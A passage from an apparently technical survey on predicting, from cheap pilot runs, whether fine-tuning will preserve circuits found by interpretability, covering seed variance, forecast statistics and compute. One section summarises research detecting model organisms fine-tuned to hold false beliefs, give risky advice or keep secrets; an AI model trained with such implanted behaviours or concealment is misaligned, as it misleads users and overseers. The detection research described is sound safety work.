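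### Stable mechanisms with unstable edges

Two different lists of edges can describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found only in one frequency band's circuit usually worked for the other bands too. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, which suggests that many subgraphs are about equally valid and each search finds one of them. If so, more examples won't necessarily make the searches agree.

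*CircuitSteer* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Its method turns a circuit into a steering vector, which researchers add to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Two random sets of examples produced sycophancy circuits whose edges had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.58, but the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Some of that agreement comes from averaging over many features. Still, disagreement about edges may not matter much to a forecaster who cares about the overall direction of a change.

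Another response is to keep only the parts that nearly every search finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs 1,000 searches, each on a random part of the dataset, and keeps a component only if it appears in a large enough share of them. In GPT-2 small, this cut the number of edges by 58% on IOI and 75% on greater-than, compared with ordinary EAP-IG circuits of the same accuracy. Because the method reuses stored computations, it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

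The method also guarantees that changing up to $r$ examples would not alter the decision about any certified component, with

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor,$$

where $p$ is the probability of deleting each example and $\tau$ is the required share of searches. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings that Anani and colleagues use by default for image models, $r$ is 1. Larger datasets allow stronger guarantees. But even a strong guarantee covers only the examples used in the search, and another training seed could still produce a different circuit.

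### A control that depended on the seed

Control experiments also involve random choices. To show that a group of heads matters, researchers often compare the effect of disabling it with that of disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu ran this control for an induction task in Pythia 1B, where the intact model's accuracy was 4%. Disabling one set of random heads raised accuracy to 36%. With eight other random sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%.

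The seed determined only which control heads to disable, and the model stayed the same. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that these layers contain heads that strongly suppress induction. Xu found no consistent explanation for the jump, and recommends testing at least five random sets of heads whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect. In OLMo 1B, accuracy under the same control stayed within about one percentage point of the intact model's accuracy for all nine seeds.

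### Fine-tuning the same model many times

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning seeds matter is behavioural. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in data order and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of answers on average.

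McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, so that "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On examples of this kind, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where random guessing would give 50%. Their MNLI scores barely reflected this difference.

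The seeds may have led the models to different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who examined whether low-loss paths connected the weights of different models. Grouping the 100 models by these connections produced essentially the same groups as sorting them by whether they used the shortcut. So a single pilot could end up in a different group from the full run, even with the same data and settings. But neither study traced circuits, and BERT is small by current standards, so the result doesn't show how often seeds change the algorithm in current language models.

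No published study seems to have traced circuits across many fine-tuning runs that differ only in seed. Chen and colleagues' repeated pilots gave similar forecasts, but those runs barely changed the model. The closest recent evidence is in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which compares 15 LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) for predicting brain scans. Two seeds produced almost unrelated weight changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the resulting changes in the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93.

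The similarity is low because of how LoRA works. The weight change is $BA$, and training hardly alters the random initial values of $A$, so two seeds almost always change the weights in unrelated directions. The weight changes of two LoRA pilots would therefore look very different even if both had learned the same thing. Activations and the effects of patching are better measures.

### Pretraining seeds

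A small-model pilot adds another source of variation, because the small and large models came from separate pretraining runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models to study pretraining seeds. Together with the originals, these models give ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed sets the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

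Most runs of the same size reached about the same accuracy, encoded grammatical and semantic information about equally well, and went through the same phases at about the same time. Their individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models with that kappa would give the same answer about 63% of the time.

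Two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues used summary statistics of each model's weights to divide training into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order, but the outliers left one state too early and later returned to earlier ones. They began to deviate long before their accuracy fell.

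Reliably predicting final accuracy took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so a short pilot is unlikely to detect such a run. Models of the training states fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter runs could also pick out the bad 410-million-parameter runs, with $R^2$ values of 0.96 or 0.97. But each value comes from a regression on only ten runs, two of which were very different from the rest, so the fit is weak evidence of how well this would work on new runs. None of the 40 smaller runs was an outlier, so pilots on smaller models might not have revealed the risk of bad runs at the largest size.

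Stable accuracy doesn't imply that the same heads do the work. Trott's comparison of Pythia seeds found heads with the same role at inconsistent positions, and Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, found a similar problem in 26 model designs. They trained each of the smaller designs 50 times and each version of GPT-2 small five times. For every head in one model, they looked for the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other model:

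$$\text{stability}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_{j}\; \text{sim}(h, j_n).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training runs, $n$ indexes the other models, $j_n$ is a head in model $n$, and sim is the average cosine similarity over 100 prompts. In a model with eight layers, stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and instability increased with depth. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads more consistent. The measure always takes the best match, so even unrelated heads would score above zero. The comparison between layers is therefore more informative than the values themselves.

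Models that rely on different heads can also behave differently. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu pretrained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories and a task that required recalling a code word. All six learned the task, but with different sets of heads. In one, disabling four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while disabling all the heads in the last two layers had almost no effect. In another, disabling four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. The second model did better on harder versions of the task, scoring 66% compared with 33% for the first.

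Xu reports that the four first-layer heads matter in both models. But head numbers are arbitrary in models with different initial weights, and the control in the second model disabled heads only in the last two layers. Perhaps disabling any four first-layer heads in that model would have done similar damage.

These results probably overstate how much fine-tuning runs on the same model vary by seed, because those runs all start with the same heads. They are more directly relevant to a small-model pilot. Running ten fine-tuning seeds on one small model samples the randomness of fine-tuning but not of pretraining. With the PolyPythias, a forecaster could instead fine-tune ten separately pretrained models of the same size.

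### Splitting the variance

The share of test-score variance that comes from measurement error can differ greatly between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between runs thus accounted for about 7% of the variance in the smaller model and 86% in the larger. A forecaster who measured seed variance only in the smaller model would have greatly underestimated it for the larger.

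The same approach works for a component's attribution score. For search $d$ in pilot $s$, write the score as

$$E_{sd} = \mu + r_s + m_{sd},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all possible pilots, $r_s$ is the deviation of this pilot and $m_{sd}$ is the measurement error. If each pilot's score is an average over $D$ searches with separate examples, these averages have variance

$$\sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{D}.$$

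Suppose a forecaster trains five pilots and runs the circuit search four times on each. For one head, the variance between searches of the same pilot is 0.016, and the variance between the five pilot averages is 0.010. Measurement error contributes $0.016/4 = 0.004$ to the variance between averages, so the seed variance is about 0.006. More searches per pilot could reduce the variance between averages by at most 0.004.

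The forecaster then searches the full run four times and compares its average with the pilots' average. If the full run differed from the pilots only in its seed, this difference would have variance $0.010 \times (1 + 1/5) = 0.012$, or a standard deviation of 0.11. With only five pilots, the difference would need to exceed about 2.8 standard deviations, or 0.30, to be significant at the 5% level. A difference of 0.35 would suggest an effect of model size or training length. Among thousands of components, many would pass this threshold by chance, so the forecaster should choose a few to test in advance or use a stricter threshold.

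For whole circuits, the forecaster can compare average overlaps, using the same number of examples for every search. Here is a hypothetical result for a short pilot:

| Comparison | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Two searches of the same pilot | 0.75 |
| Two pilots with different seeds | 0.60 |
| A pilot and the full run | 0.40 |

Measurement error alone limits agreement to about 0.75, and different seeds lower it to 0.60. Agreement falls further, to 0.40, between the pilots and the full run, which is evidence that the pilots are too short. If it had stayed at 0.60, the full run would have differed from the pilots no more than they differed from each other. These drops aren't exact shares of the disagreement, because Jaccard similarities don't add up the way variances do.

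If the developer has already chosen the seed and data order for the full run, one short pilot should use the same ones, so that neither causes differences between the two runs before the pilot stops. Pilots with other seeds are still useful because they show whether the forecast depends on a particular data order.

### How many seeds?

Often the important question is whether the full run will replace the pretrained circuit. Let $q$ be the share of pilot seeds that would lead to replacement. If $n$ independent pilots all reuse the circuit, the 95% upper bound on $q$ is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

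$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Pilots, all showing reuse | 95% upper bound on the replacement rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 29 | 10% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

Five clean pilots are thus compatible with replacement in nearly half of all runs. That bound is a worst case, though, and would make a poor forecast. A forecaster who initially treated every replacement rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would put the chance of replacement in the next run at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ clean pilots, which is 14% after five and 8% after ten. Starting from the published record, in which reuse is much more common than replacement, would give lower figures.

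The bound also assumes that every test result is correct. If the tests detected only half of all replacements, five pilots with no detected replacement would be compatible with a true replacement rate of up to 90%. With so few seeds, checking whether the tests detect the replacement in a run known to have replaced its circuit could be more useful than training another pilot.

Only separate training runs count as separate pilots. Ten checkpoints from one run, or ten circuit searches on one finished model, still cover only one seed.

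### Shared bias and unusual full runs

The bounds in the table apply only to the conditions the pilots ran under. If a circuit changes only after 5,000 updates, ten pilots of 1,000 updates will all miss the change. Their results will also agree, which makes the wrong forecast look reliable. Ten pilots on a model too small to learn a rare rule have the same problem.

For a component's score, let $b$ be the bias that all the pilots share, and $\sigma^2$ the variance from seeds and remaining measurement error, assumed equal in the pilots and the full run. The expected squared error of a forecast based on the average of $n$ pilots is

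$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the error is 0.110 with one pilot and 0.101 with ten, and it never falls below 0.100 however many pilots are run. Once a few seeds give similar results, it makes more sense to use the remaining compute for a longer run or a larger model, which could reveal the bias.

Even with no bias and unlimited pilots, an error of $\sigma^2$ remains because the full run has its own seed. If one run in ten replaces its circuit, a 90% forecast of reuse is correct, even though the full run may turn out to be one that replaces it. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs were outliers, and a developer who had trained only one of those two would have had no similar run to compare it with. A second full run with a different seed would help to tell an outlier from a biased forecast, but developers could rarely afford one for an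 expensive model.

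## How well pilot runs predict behaviour, and what that leaves open

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts of circuits, because measuring a score requires no circuit search and there is little doubt about what counts as a match. Circuit forecasts can therefore be judged against the accuracy of score forecasts.

### Predicting a score from 100 training steps

*TuneAhead* predicts accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It collects 24 numbers for each planned run. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and how badly the base model predicts its text. The other ten come from a 100-step probe run and include how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates and how far the weights move. *TuneAhead* trains a model made of many small decision trees on finished runs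 to predict final accuracy from these numbers.

The researchers produced more than 1,300 finished runs by varying the data, learning rate and batch size. Some datasets had only 500 examples, and some had up to 20% wrong labels. The table shows how well different methods predicted 370 held-out runs, measured by root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Method | Information used | Error (percentage points) | Within 3 points |
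|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stop extrapolation | Straight line through the probe's validation loss | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset only | The 14 dataset descriptors | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Probe only | The 10 probe measurements | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| ProxyLM | Accuracy of smaller models | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| *TuneAhead* | Dataset descriptors and probe | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Straight-line extrapolation did worst, although it used the same 100 steps. The full method has learned from finished runs which early signs precede which results, so it doesn't rely on early trends continuing. A mechanistic version would need hundreds of finished runs with traced circuits, and no such collection seems to exist.

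The error of 1.47 points probably makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. The reported $R^2$ values imply that final accuracies had a standard deviation of roughly 17 points, so many runs were easy to tell apart. If a developer's candidate runs had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same error would give an $R^2$ of about 0.76. The researchers also averaged each final accuracy over three seeds, which removed some of the variation a developer would face when training only once. Many datasets were variants of the same public sources, so the held-out runs probably closely resembled some of the training runs.

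The error rose to 5.02 points when there were only 400 finished runs of Llama-3-8B to learn from. The researchers attribute the increase to the smaller number of runs and say a substantially different base model may need its own set of finished runs.

A developer can use these forecasts to decide which runs to complete. With a target of 55% accuracy, the method selected 36% of the held-out runs for full training, including 94.5% of those that would have reached the target. This saved 58% of the compute after accounting for the probes, but that figure doesn't appear to account for the finished runs used to train the predictor.

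Adding the probe to the dataset descriptors reduced the error by 58%. Chen and colleagues' extrapolation closed 5% to 22% of the gap between the static baseline and a perfect list of components. The two measures are not equivalent, and a perfect list may be unattainable, but the probe clearly improved the score forecast more than the extrapolation improved the circuit forecast.

### When a longer probe helps

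Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how much a longer probe can improve a forecast. All three also worked on *TuneAhead*. They split the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)\right].$$

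Here $R$ is the final score, $I_c$ is everything known after $c$ probe steps, and $I_\infty$ is the complete record of training. The first term is the error that would remain even with that record. The second term shrinks as the probe gets longer.

Luo and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the late stages of training, the reducible error can't fall faster than a power law, $Kc^{-\alpha}$. If it follows that law with $\alpha = 1$, doubling the probe's length halves the reducible error. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the probe has to be 32 times as long to halve it.

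The researchers ran 1,500 fine-tuning runs at each probe length for every task and used the spread between runs as a proxy for forecast error. On SST-2, a sentiment classification task, the uncertainty disappeared with a very short probe, so the dataset descriptors were nearly enough to make the forecast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the uncertainty fell slowly as the probe got longer. Tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels stayed unpredictable however long the probe was.

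Luo and colleagues attribute the uncertainty on these noisy tasks to the irreducible term, which doesn't quite fit their definition. The complete record of training includes the final weights, so the irreducible term should contain only randomness in the evaluation. If noisy labels make different seeds end with different scores, that variation belongs in the reducible term.

They also derive the probe length at which the penalty for one more step equals the reduction in expected error, and conclude that slowly resolving tasks need longer probes. That conclusion depends on the starting point. Suppose two tasks each have a reducible error of 4 squared points after 100 steps, and each probe step carries a penalty equivalent to 0.01 squared points. The best probe length is 200 steps for the task with $\alpha = 1$ but only about 83 for the one with $\alpha = 0.2$, because extra steps reduce the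 slow task's error so little.

The two-term split would also hold if $R$ were a head's attribution score in the finished model. The power law would be less reliable, because Luo and colleagues derive it for a stable phase of training and exclude abrupt changes, such as a late reorganisation.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026) covers a much larger set of runs, with 23,788 small image classifiers trained from scratch for up to 15 epochs each. Its predictors used the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and measurements from the first five epochs, and reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 to 0.99 for final accuracy. Gradient and weight measurements improved on the loss and accuracy curves in all six combinations of network and dataset, though sometimes only negligibly. These results may not carry over to fine-tuning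 language models, and five epochs is a third of a full 15-epoch run.

### Predicting a larger model's loss

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changing the training data affects small and large models alike. They pretrained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. Correlations were weaker on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models (40 million parameters).

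A small and a large model's losses can be highly correlated even if one model performs better than the other. If three datasets give the small model losses of 4.0, 3.8 and 3.5 and the large one 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5, the correlation is perfect, but the large model's loss is always 1.0 lower. The small model's losses are enough to choose the best dataset, but forecasting the large model's loss from them also requires knowing the gap.

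On the HellaSwag and COPA tasks, some small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still correlated strongly with the large model's. A small model can therefore help predict how data will affect a larger model even when the small model can't do the task. In that case, though, tracing the small model's circuit might reveal little about how the large model finds the right answer.

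Small models also have to be trained well to predict larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of larger ones, up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 random hyperparameter settings per size, they couldn't find a reliable trend. The trend became clear with 64 settings and accurate with 256.

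Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one that close, a researcher would have to try 37 settings at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, a small-model pilot that copies the full run's settings could end with an unusual circuit only because those settings don't suit the small model.

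Lourie and colleagues also warn against extrapolating far beyond the measured sizes. They compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale activations. The design predicted to do better at large sizes depended on whether each design's curve could level off at its own minimum loss or both had to level off at the same one.

### Forecasting individual outputs

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to forecast a model's outputs instead of its scores. They wanted to predict which training passages a model would memorise, since some might contain private information. They gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted it as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

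The table shows forecasts for the 12-billion-parameter model. Precision is the share of passages memorised in the cheaper run that the full model also memorised. Recall is the share of the full model's memorised passages that the cheaper run also memorised. The compute figures are estimates based on parameter count and the amount of training text.

| Cheaper run | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
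|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model, complete run | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 1.4B model, complete run | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 2.8B model, complete run | 23% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 6.9B model, complete run | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 12B model, stopped early | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 12B model, stopped early | 30% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 12B model, stopped early | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Biderman and colleagues found that if a smaller or shorter run had memorised a passage, the full model very probably would too. But a run's failure to memorise a passage was poor evidence that the full model wouldn't, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model missed 45% of the passages that the full model memorised. They therefore advise against using small models to rule out memorisation.

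For the same compute, these smaller models had better recall than the large model did when stopped early. The comparison is approximate because the test of early stopping covered only text from the first part of training.

Short pilots and small-model pilots would sometimes miss the same change. *Pythia* (2023) reports a link between a model's accuracy and how often relevant terms occurred in its training data. The link appeared only after 65,000 pretraining steps, 45% of the run, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. A pilot that stopped before then would not have shown it, and neither would most small-model pilots, even if they ran to the end.

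### From behaviour to mechanism

Even if a pilot predicts the full run's score almost perfectly, the full run could use a different circuit that gives the same answers on the test. Fine-tuned BERT models with nearly equal scores generalised very differently, and the heads in Pythia-160m exchanged roles while its performance remained stable.

Bayes' rule shows when a score can help to choose between two algorithms. If $A$ and $B$ are the algorithms and $E$ is the test result,

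$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

In the IOI example, let $A$ be finding the duplicated name and outputting the other one, and let $B$ be copying the second name. Suppose a forecaster considers $A$ four times as likely as $B$. If the recipient is always the second name in the test sentences, both algorithms give the same answers, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1 even if the model gets every sentence right.

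A test that includes a few sentences with the recipient first would help distinguish the two algorithms only if the forecast were precise enough. If such sentences make up 1% of the test, the algorithms' overall scores differ by about one percentage point, which is less than the typical error of *TuneAhead*. Scoring those sentences separately would reveal the difference.

Behaviour can give some evidence about mechanisms, especially when two models make the same unusual mistakes. Khaddaj and colleagues found that, across training datasets, small and large models' losses on individual examples were often highly correlated on HellaSwag, but less so on SQuAD. Correlated losses on individual examples are stronger evidence of similarity than matching average scores. However, two models trained on the same misleading text could learn the same mistakes even if they use different circuits.

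A shared relationship between loss and accuracy doesn't show that models work alike, either. Lourie and colleagues found that their two transformer designs had similar accuracy on downstream tasks when they had the same pretraining loss. They didn't compare the models' circuits, so the two designs may have used different algorithms. Changing the training data can also break the relationship, which limits its use for comparing fine-tuning datasets.

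### Tests that separate mechanisms

One response is to test the model on sentences where the two algorithms disagree, such as those with the recipient first. Suppose the model would answer such a sentence correctly 95% of the time under $A$ and 5% under $B$. A single correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of $A$ by 19, from 4:1 to 76:1. A few such sentences can therefore be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones.

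But the result only favours $A$ over $B$. A third algorithm that outputs whichever name differs from the most recent one would also get both kinds of sentence right. The forecaster can distinguish it from $A$ by using Wang and colleagues' sentences in which both names occur twice. The third algorithm would still find the recipient, but $A$ would have trouble, as GPT-2 small did.

These tests can rule out algorithms that someone has thought of, but the model may always be using one that nobody has tested. It may also be using more than one. If a fine-tuned model gets 70% of the recipient-first sentences right, it might combine the outputs of two algorithms on every sentence, or use one algorithm for some phrasings and the other for the rest. Sorting the errors by phrasing would help distinguish these cases, though the model might also get some sentences wrong for reasons unrelated to either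 algorithm.

Even a complete record of the model's answers wouldn't reveal backup heads, and it wouldn't identify the components that produced the answers, since the same algorithm can run in different heads. It may not show which algorithm the model uses either, because different algorithms can give the same answers, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods.

Which mechanism the finished model uses matters little to someone who only needs its answers, as long as the possible mechanisms agree on every input it will receive. It matters more to someone who wants to edit a circuit or monitor particular heads. Further fine-tuning could also make two mechanisms that previously agreed give different answers.

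If the pilot passes a separating test, that shows only how the pilot behaves. The forecaster still has to predict the full run's score on the same test and then check the prediction against the actual score.

Training a predictor like *TuneAhead* on such scores would provide some evidence about mechanisms without a circuit search for every finished run. But these scores may be much harder to predict than MMLU accuracy, because they can vary widely between seeds even when ordinary scores hardly change. Averaging over three seeds could hide this variation, since a forecast of 50% might be accurate on average even if most runs scored close to 0% or 100%.

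## Planning a pilot and acting on its result

A developer planning a pilot run first decides what to forecast and how to score the forecast. The developer then chooses the pilot, matches its conditions to those of the full run, sets the number of seeds and records the forecast. During the full run, the developer checks the forecast at points chosen in advance and revises it if necessary. This procedure combines findings from separate studies, and no published work seems to have tested it as a whole.

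### Fixing the claim and choosing the pilot

A developer who has analysed a circuit in the pretrained model might want to know whether the analysis will still apply after fine-tuning. A suitable claim would be that the old circuit will account for at least half of the task effect in the finished model. The developer would score this claim by measuring the circuit's faithfulness there, and would support the score with a test of the heads' roles.

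If no result would change the developer's plans, a pilot isn't worth running. Even for a developer who needs to choose which components to train, Chen and colleagues suggest that the static baseline or a brief probing run may be good enough when the task is easy and compute is very limited.

A claim about particular heads requires a short pilot, while a claim about late changes usually requires a complete fine-tuning run on a small model.

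### What the pilots cost

A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training at

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. The table applies the rule to a 32-billion-parameter model and 1 billion tokens of fine-tuning data.

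| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of the full run | Share with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 32 billion | 1 billion | $1.92 \times 10^{20}$ | 100% | – |
| Small-model pilot | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 4.7% | 23% |
| Short pilot | 32 billion | 10 million | $1.92 \times 10^{18}$ | 1% | 5% |

The short pilot uses less compute here only because it stops so early. If it ran on 4.7% of the data, it would use as much compute as the complete small-model run. It also needs much larger hardware, because full-parameter training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. That is 512 GB for the large model and 24 GB for the small one, before counting activations.

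The compute needed for circuit discovery depends mostly on the method. Suppose a search of the large model uses 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which take about $8 \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 50{,}000 = 1.28 \times 10^{16}$ operations, less than 0.01% of the full run. Exact patching needs one forward pass for each of 4,000 heads and MLPs, which takes $1.28 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is 6.7% of the full run and more than the small-model pilot uses. Screening with attribution scores and then patching the top 100 components exactly would take less than 0.2% of the full run.

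These figures leave out some of the work. Chen and colleagues compared models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and found that the time needed to locate components grew faster than model size. They attribute this to the extra memory and computation that interpretability methods need. Testing functional roles also takes researchers' time, which could easily cost more than the compute for a short pilot.

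### Crossing size and length

A developer can combine the two kinds of pilot to forecast a late change in the large model. The numbers in this example are hypothetical and give the share of the task effect that the old circuit carries.

| Model | Short run | Complete run |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Large | 0.95 | to be forecast |

In the small model, the share falls by 0.20 between the short run and the complete one. If the late change is equally large in both models, the forecast for the full run is

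$$0.95 + (0.70 - 0.90) = 0.75.$$

The old circuit would then still account for most of the effect, and the developer would predict that the full run will reuse it. A checkpoint from the complete small run can serve as the short small run, so by the compute figures above, the design takes 5.7% of the full run's compute, or 28% with five seeds. Both short runs then have to follow the full learning-rate schedule and stop early, because a compressed schedule would introduce another difference between the runs.

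The forecast fails if the late change depends on model size. Suppose the data contain a rule that only the large model can learn, and learning it lowers the old circuit's share by 0.60 instead of 0.20. The share would end at 0.35 in the full run, so the developer should have forecast replacement under the half-share criterion. If the small model changed late only because it had to build a mechanism that the large model already had, the large model might not change late in the run, and the share would end at 0.95. The three pilot results are the same in all these cases, so the developer can't use them to tell which forecast is right.

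Whether two changes count as "equally large" also depends on the scale. In the small model, the odds (the share divided by the remainder) fall from 9 to 2.33, a factor of 0.26. Applying the same factor to the large model's odds of 19 gives 4.9, or a share of 0.83. A forecast made this way can never exceed 1, as it could with plain addition. But if the odds calculation and plain addition led to different conclusions, the design would not support either.

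A third model size can test the assumption. Suppose the share falls late in training by 0.20 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.35 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The step from 7 to 32 billion parameters is about as large on a log scale as the step from 1.5 to 7 billion, so extending this increase with size gives a fall of 0.50 and a forecast of 0.45. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but they would be enough to justify withdrawing the confident forecast of reuse. The extra run would use another 22% of the full run's compute.

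### Matching the data

Training a pilot only on examples of the task of interest can affect the model in ways that a broader mixture would not, although it should change the task's circuit fastest.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had been through fine-tuning for a single purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes, giving risky financial advice or keeping a word secret. The researchers ran each model and its parent on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer:

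$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{parent}}_j(x_i)\right].$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_i$, and $j$ covers the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning data, but when the researchers converted these differences into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. Adding the difference to the activations while a model generated text made its output resemble the training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only send the models up to 50 prompts.

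Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations toward cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with the parent model's. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better.

Mixing in pretraining data removed most of the trace. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding 4,000 pretraining samples reduced it substantially, and adding 80,000 brought the steered text close to the baseline in all three models. The mixture sometimes weakened learning too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses much more varied data, left little or no detectable trace.

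A pilot on narrow data may therefore misrepresent a broad full run. Components that produce the constant shift could get high attribution scores in the pilot but play no part in the circuit after the full run. This is an inference, because Minder and colleagues measured activations but did not trace circuits.

Mixing may, however, dilute the trace without removing it. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) later compared the two models' output logits and counted which tokens' logits fine-tuning raised most often. They found more topic words than the activation method did at every mixing ratio they tested, up to two parts pretraining data to one part fine-tuning data.

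In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters and adjusted the training so that different versions showed a behaviour about equally often. They then used another AI model to interpret the activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. Some of the reduction that Minder and colleagues found could therefore come from weaker learning, although the two studies also used different methods and data.

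When Szablewski and colleagues taught one behaviour with synthetic examples instead of examples from existing datasets, the behaviour was consistently harder to identify, even at the same strength. The order of the data made little difference, but they tested only three orders, for one behaviour.

The safest choice of pilot data is a random sample of the full run's actual mixture, without extra cleaning or synthetic substitutes, but random sampling works badly for rare examples. If 20 of 10,000 examples teach a special rule, a 1% sample has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. Deliberately including one would make the rule five times as common as in the full run. A pilot of this size can't support a fair forecast for the rule in either case, so the forecaster should make no claims about it.

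### Matching the learning rate

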